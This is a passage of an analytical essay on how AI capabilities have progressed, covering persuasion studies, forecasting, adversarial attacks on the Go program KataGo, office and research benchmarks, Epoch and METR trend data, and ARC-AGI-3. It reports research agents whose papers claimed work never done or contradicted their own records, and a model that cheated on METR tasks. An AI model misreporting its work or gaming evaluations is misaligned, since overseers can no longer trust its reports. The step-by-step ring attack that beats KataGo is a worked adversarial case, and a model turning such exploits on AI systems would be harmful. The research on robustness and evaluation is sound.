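Sotala's idea was that a machine could learn social skills from records, but records contain little about untried tactics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI could outperform experts without any such tactics.

The study included four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows the average change in agreement compared with the control group, and the AI's lead over each group of human persuaders.

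| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had several advantages. They included four world champions, chose the political positions for everyone, and averaged eight hours of paid preparation, and the best could win £1,000. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 individual persuaders reliably did better than the AI average.

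The AI won mainly by writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

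This is very close to what the expertise view predicts. The AI did roughly what a good debater does, but much more of it. However, quantity helps most in typed conversation. An AI that had to speak aloud couldn't deliver 300 words in a second, so its lead over a doorstep canvasser might be much smaller.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers. The effects on political opinions mostly faded. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

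### Forecasting

Forecasting is harder to practise, because the answer may not arrive for months. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a tournament in which language models and people give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model had 0.101 (lower is better). The best models had already passed the general public. If the institute's trend held, they would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a wide margin of error.

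A machine could also imitate a crowd, since it is easy to combine the answers of a hundred copies of a model. In the Good Judgment Project, according to Sotala, algorithms that combined many people's forecasts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in 86% of daily forecasts. Combining copies of a model helps less if they make the same mistakes.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurs

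A program can be far better than people on average and still have a serious weakness. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program.

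A Go player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The most effective attack uses this rule as follows:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring.
2. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

People can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, used it to beat a top program without help from a computer.

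KataGo received perfect feedback in training, since every game had a clear winner. But a program learns from self-play only about the positions that come up, and these rings apparently came up too rarely. A person who lost this way would watch for rings in the next game, but KataGo kept losing because its network stayed fixed.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training programs on hand-made examples of the attack, training them against a series of new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with other versions of the ring trick.

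For the fourth step, this matters most in domains with opponents. A network's defenders would look for weaknesses in an AI attacker, while a mathematics problem involves no such opponent. Without the general ability to notice that something strange is happening, a superhuman system may lose to a much weaker opponent that has studied it.

### Long computer tasks

AI systems still fail at much ordinary office work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues, consists of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the original tests, completing 20.6% of the tasks. By late November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* with 44.3%. Anthropic reported 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but according to Steel.dev's *OSWorld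 2*, the company modified the tasks and the grading, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

A job counts as complete only if the system passes every checkpoint, as Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains, and there are about 27 checkpoints per job. Claude Opus 5 earned 77.7% of the available partial credit. If it earned full credit on the 44.3% of jobs it completed, then on the others it averaged

$$\frac{77.7-44.3}{100-44.3} \approx 60\%$$

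It typically did more than half of the work on jobs it failed to complete, but a person still has to finish an expense claim that is 60% done.

Yuan and colleagues found that the systems they tested had little trouble with individual clicks or writing code. But the systems forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they could have asked the user. They spent under 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. This work doesn't require unusual intelligence, but it does require keeping track of a changing situation, which is never necessary for solving a Tier 4 mathematics problem.

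### Research without a fixed target

AI research is a useful test because some of it has a fixed target and some doesn't. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite several projects in which AI agents outperformed human experts at improving a specific number, such as the training efficiency of a small language model. They then tested agents on research questions with no number to improve.

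One test used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and chips for experiments. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, all without human help on the engineering. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

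The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the original researchers had first tried, but abandoned them after weak tests on small datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

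Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who defend the gradual view, were also among the researchers, though they published the reviews so others could check them. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced nearly all the same failures.

A larger study with newer models had a similar result. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents, which were given the conditions in advance, each attempted all 15 problems. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own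 records. GPT-6 Astra did best on that check; 11 of its 15 papers passed.

The grading was strict, since missing one condition was enough to fail. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which makes comparisons between models less reliable. But the results are relevant to Sotala's prediction about physics. Several of the problems were in plasma physics, and all of them needed only computation. The agents could therefore run every experiment themselves, but they still failed. About half of the problems required them to decide which experiment would answer the question, and they had no score to show whether they had chosen well.

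### Does checkable feedback explain the pattern?

A reliable check helps an AI system in two ways. During training, it shows which attempts to reinforce. While the system is working, it lets the system make many attempts and keep one that passes. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A system that succeeds only 1% of the time would therefore have a 99.3% chance of solving the problem within 500 attempts.

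This works only if the check rarely accepts wrong answers. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and a fraction $f$ of the incorrect ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

With $p$ at 1%, this share is 91% if $f$ is 0.1%, but 17% if $f$ is 5%. Lean almost never accepts a false proof, but nobody knows how often an AI reviewer would accept a bad research paper. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers their AI reviewers rejected deserved it, so the reviewers may have been discerning or may simply have rejected everything.

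The best evidence that checks matter comes from comparing the same model's results on different work. According to Snorkel AI, GPT-6 Astra completes 68% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark that also draws on researchers' own work but uses tasks an agent can definitely complete. None of the model's 15 follow-up papers met the scientists' conditions. Because the same model took both tests, its generality can't explain the difference.

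However, the tasks may have required different amounts of general reasoning. Work without a reliable check often also involves problems nobody has seen before, so a lack of feedback and a lack of general reasoning would usually cause the same failures. The most informative cases are those where the two explanations predict different results.

| Task | Can a program check the result? | How new is the work? | AI result |
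|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Yes | New problems with known solutions | 97.6% solved |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Yes | Nobody had solved the problems | 3% solved |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Mostly | Ordinary work in changing situations | 44.3% completed |
| Written persuasion | No, researchers have to ask people | Mostly existing facts and arguments | Better than every human group |
| Follow-up papers in science | Only against the scientists' conditions | New research | 0 of 135 met the conditions |

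Checkable feedback alone doesn't explain why the Erdős score is so low or why AI is so good at persuasion. The novelty of the work fits both results better, but neither explanation fits every case. Snorkel AI also lists a benchmark of 101 tasks in building financial models in spreadsheets. This work is fairly routine and has a pass mark, yet the best system passes only 15.8% of the tasks.

The ability to check results may explain how quickly AI improves better than it explains how good AI is at a given moment. The rate of full completion on OSWorld 2.0 more than doubled in about five months, and scores on Tier 4 rose from 5% to nearly 100% in 14 months. Developers can train systems on similar tasks and measure every gain, but they have no comparable way to train a system to choose good research questions. People seem to have the same difficulty. Sotala cites a 2014 review of many studies,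 which found that practice improves performance more in predictable activities.

### What general models can show about narrow ability

Most of the recent successes come from general models, so they don't show that narrow ability is enough to master a domain. GPT-6 Astra does more than mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that it also leads in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The persuasion experiments used ordinary commercial models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards the new skill at attacking networks as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. General language models also won the Olympiad gold medals.

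Chess and Go are still the best evidence that a machine can surpass people with no general reasoning. The newer cases support a weaker claim, that a system can surpass people in a domain while its general reasoning is still below theirs. The fourth step requires only this weaker claim. I think the evidence for it is good in written persuasion and in mathematics problems with definite answers, but weaker in security, where nobody has compared the systems with the best human attackers under realistic conditions.

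These cases fit poorly with Pinker's domain-by-domain prediction, because the same models have become strong in several domains. They also fit poorly with Byrnes's prediction that general reasoning would come first, because models now lead in some domains but fail at expense claims.

Pinker's prediction could survive in a modified form. Developers train general models on mathematics, programming and many other kinds of task, so one network may contain many separately trained skills. To help settle this, a developer could leave every security task out of a model's reinforcement learning and see whether its skill at security still rose with its other abilities. If it did, skill would be transferring between domains, as the strong conclusion requires. If it didn't, developers would have to supply practice for each new domain, and progress would be slowest in domains where nobody can tell good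 work from bad.

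## Whether adding a component has produced jumps or steeper trends

The closest recent test of adding a component is reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning. Language models could already write out intermediate steps when a user asked for them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to do this at length by reinforcing the kinds of reasoning that led to good answers. Other companies had their own versions within months. This case is useful because the component was introduced at a known date, and dozens of benchmarks cover models from before and after it. If the missing-piece view is right, scores should jump around that date, whereas the gradual view implies one more small step on the old trend.

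### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark covers the whole period, because models tend to score close to zero on a hard new test and close to full marks a few years later. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines more than 50 benchmarks. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, a model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. A statistical procedure estimates capability and difficulty together, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

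The procedure belongs to a family of models that psychologists use to score exams. If a model has capability $C$ and a benchmark has difficulty $D$, then roughly

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $a$ measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Take a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 135 and an $a$ of 0.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 on the index, would score 27%. o1-preview, at 135.9, would score 54%, and the full version of o1, at 142.7, would score 82%. A few points on the index can therefore make a large difference on a suitable test.

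The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Nobody can show that gaining a point takes as much work near the top of the scale as it does lower down, so a faster rise in scores may not mean that progress has sped up.

### The size of the step

In Epoch AI's table of models, scores rose by 3.3 points a year between GPT-4, with 125.8 points in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took the lead with 130.0 in June 2024. Twelve weeks later, o1-preview came out with a score 5.85 points higher, a gain that would have taken 1.8 years at that pace. Subtracting the twelve weeks, as AI Impacts does when it measures discontinuities, puts o1-preview about a year and a half ahead of the trend.

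The choice of trend makes a big difference, though. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses data starting in December 2021, so it includes the steep rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and gives an earlier rate of 8.3 points a year.

| Model | Release | Score | Years ahead at 3.3 points a year | Years ahead at 8.3 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
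| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

None of these comes close to ten years' progress, the minimum AI Impacts required to count a jump. But at 8.3 points a year, ten years' progress would be 83 points, more than twice the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which led the index in June 2026.

The first step may also be smaller than it looks. The uncertainty ranges of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (127.3 to 137.5) and o1-preview (132.4 to 141.8) overlap a good deal. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, scored 134.3, only a point and a half below o1-preview, even though it did not write long chains of reasoning before answering.

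Two DeepSeek models allow a cleaner comparison because they share the same pretrained network. V3, the ordinary model, came out in December 2024, and R1, the reasoning model, came out a month later. V3 has 133.0 points and R1 has 139.7, a difference equal to about ten months of progress at the rate of 8.3 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 18% more training computation in total than V3. Reasoning training evidently produced a large gain for the computation it used, but it did not turn a weak system into a superhuman one.

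### The steeper trend afterwards

The larger change came after the step. The best score rose by 18.6 points in the 16 months between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 13.8 points a year. This rate excludes the step itself and is still well above both earlier rates. Epoch AI's own fit, on data up to December 2025, gives 15.5 points a year after the change. That is 1.85 times the earlier rate, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

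The dates in that fit make it harder to credit reasoning training for the change. The best estimate is 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released, and the 90% interval ends on 19 August, still before its release.

The method may explain this. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that had to meet, and lines like that can't show a jump. A jump followed by a steeper climb will look like a bend that came earlier. Suppose the index had risen by 8.3 points a year until o1-preview, jumped by 3 points, and then risen by 15.5 a year. Extended backwards, the steeper line meets the old one

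$$\frac{3}{15.5-8.3} \approx 0.42$$

years earlier, which is in April 2024. So the early date is compatible with a change in September, but it is equally compatible with something that started in the spring. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* warns that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break allows.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, and repeated this with later dates. It applied the test to the index, METR's time horizons, a combined score on several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher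 and rose two to three times as fast. However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so a sudden break is not the only good description of the data.

#### Other possible causes

In the same few months that companies introduced reasoning training, they also began using much more computation for each answer and more reinforcement learning of every kind. Epoch AI's label "reasoning models" covers all of these changes, and its data can't separate their effects.

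The scores are evidence against one rival explanation, that companies simply trained bigger models. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 without reasoning training, used about 18 times as much training computation as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's estimates. It scored 137.6, two points less than DeepSeek's R1 had scored a month earlier with roughly 1% as much training computation. Size still helped, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4 by nearly 12 points, but that gain took two years, so it averaged only 6 points a year.

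The steeper trend may also be temporary. When reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a company's training computation, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. At 20%, Byrnes's rough guess for 2026, a tenfold increase makes the total 2.8 times as large, and at 50% it makes it 5.5 times as large. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues on these grounds that progress on METR's tasks would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. If so, the faster trend would be a jump spread over a few years. The index showed no slowdown by the spring of 2026. It rose at about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

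The speed-up may also be narrower than a general index suggests. WeirdML V2 was the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and companies have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change there would be hard to detect, and its result is only weak evidence that reasoning training helps mainly where companies apply it.

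A trend can steepen without a new component. METR, for example, attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with the research.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures progress in a unit with a natural meaning, the time a skilled person needs for a task. It gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and records how often they succeed on tasks of each length. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If that length is $h$, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is roughly

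$$P = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

where $k$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour and a $k$ of 1, a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon does not mean that the model works for an hour, or that it can do everything a person does in one.

On this measure, the first reasoning model produced no jump. The table uses METR's original task set, as Epoch AI reproduces the results.

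| Model | Release | Reasoning training | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 19 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | No | 30 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 39 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 289 minutes |

The long-run trend, a doubling about every 196 days, would have raised the best horizon from 19 minutes to 25 by the time o1-preview came out. o1-preview fell slightly short of that, and o1 was only about a month ahead of the trend. But between o1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 119 days. The trend became steeper with hardly any initial jump, which fits neither a sudden breakthrough nor a continuation of the old pace.

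METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for longer and shorter periods, using the original tasks and an enlarged set.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Growth per year, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

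All three periods end with the same recent models, so the shorter periods show the speed-up more clearly. But they include fewer models, and the choice of tasks affects the trends they show. When METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. This made the trend between them steeper, even though the models' abilities had not changed.

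#### Why the recent values are unreliable

The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the January table, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

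Since then, models have become too capable for METR's tasks to measure them reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, calculated that the old trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Globaia puts the record at roughly 17 hours by April, but METR considers anything above 16 hours less reliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Metavert also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated. That range is too wide for METR's chart to show whether the trend in 2026 was steeper, unchanged or flatter.

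*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) tested the model on short problems that it had to answer without writing out any steps. The paper estimates Astra's 50% horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the problems. An earlier study by the same researchers, with data up to April 2026, had predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes at the end of the decade. Astra was about three years ahead of that forecast, on a measure that excludes written reasoning, the component that companies had added. Perhaps practice at written reasoning also improves what a network can do without writing, or perhaps OpenAI changed something it has not described.

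### ARC-AGI-3 and memory

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to general reasoning. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, built a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to win. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so blind trial and error scores poorly. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

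The best AI system scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this a "noticeable step-function change". The intermediate systems support Christiano's claim about slightly worse predecessors, but they came only weeks or months apart, which left little time to react to them.

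The same model scored 99.9% when ARC Prize changed the *harness*, the software that shows the model each position and passes on its moves. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It keeps the notes a model chooses to write but throws away the private reasoning behind each move. In the version OpenAI examined, it also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The second harness uses the company's own system, which keeps the private reasoning and replaces a long history with a summary.

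| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with memory and no private reasoning than with the maximum amount of private reasoning and no memory of it. Losing private reasoning may also explain the odd result at low effort. A model with no private reasoning has to think in its visible notes, which the standard harness keeps, whereas a model that reasons briefly in private may write down less and lose the rest. This is a guess, since ARC Prize does not explain the result.

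#### What the gap shows about memory

The gap is good evidence for one part of the missing-piece view, that a system lacking a single component can look much less capable than it is. A player that forgets why it made each move has to work out the game again every turn. Astra also used about half as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with its memory intact as without it, on the games it solved both ways.

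However, nobody invented a component in September. OpenAI's products already kept their reasoning and summarised long histories, but the standard harness prevented the model from doing so. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the popular comparison between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9% mixes two tests. On a like-for-like basis, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

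Memory was also not enough by itself. In OpenAI's own test, the same two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, which is still far from perfect, so Astra must have improved in other ways too. ARC Prize noticed that Astra wrote unusually compact notes, in its own shorthand, that recorded where objects were and how they would move. Memory helps more when a system has a better model of the game, because it can store more useful information.

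Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.2% in the standard harness, completed every level with the company's own software. This is so far only a company's claim about its own product, but if other researchers confirm it on the hidden games, much of the apparent progress between Opus 5 and Astra would disappear.

This memory lasts for one game and lets a model keep its train of thought over a few hundred moves, which is much less than continual learning would require. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models replayed a complex board game and struggled to learn from their earlier attempts. ARC-AGI-3's games are also short and fully predictable. Even so, Astra with its memory needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in learning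 from few attempts, but in this setting people lost it within six months.

### Scores that turn steady progress into jumps

Some jumps come from the way a test awards marks. The best-known dispute about this began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected examples of "emergent abilities", meaning abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On tasks such as arithmetic, scores stayed near zero across a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. Asking models to write out their reasoning likewise helped only those above a certain size.

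Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often produces the jump. For example, six successive models could show a jump on sums with ten-digit answers if the test counts an answer as correct only when every digit is right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Digits right on average | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
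| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column rises sharply only near the end, as in Byrnes's twenty-step problem. On a test of 100 questions, each of the first two models would most likely score zero, although the second is clearly better. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, the improvement was smooth.

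ARC-AGI-3 may work in a similar way. ARC Prize lists four abilities that its games require: exploring, modelling, setting goals, and planning. If a system had to get all four right to complete a level, each with the same independent probability, the scores of 0.5%, 7.8%, 30.2% and 62.7% would correspond to success rates of 27%, 53%, 74% and 89% on each ability. Each ability would have improved quickly, but much less abruptly than the overall score, which rose from almost nothing. The real scoring is more complicated, and this calculation shows only that the scores could have risen this way without a sudden change in any one ability.

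The Epoch index reduces this problem because its formula stretches out differences near the top and bottom of each benchmark. METR's horizons also reduce it, because models that have mastered the short tasks can still improve on longer ones. This is probably why both measures show a modest step or none where single benchmarks show large jumps.

Scoring doesn't explain every jump, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a certain point, even on measures that give partial credit. Such measures can also be the wrong ones for practical purposes. A bank can't use a sum with nine correct digits out of ten, so it would get no benefit from the first few models in the table and a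 great deal from the last.
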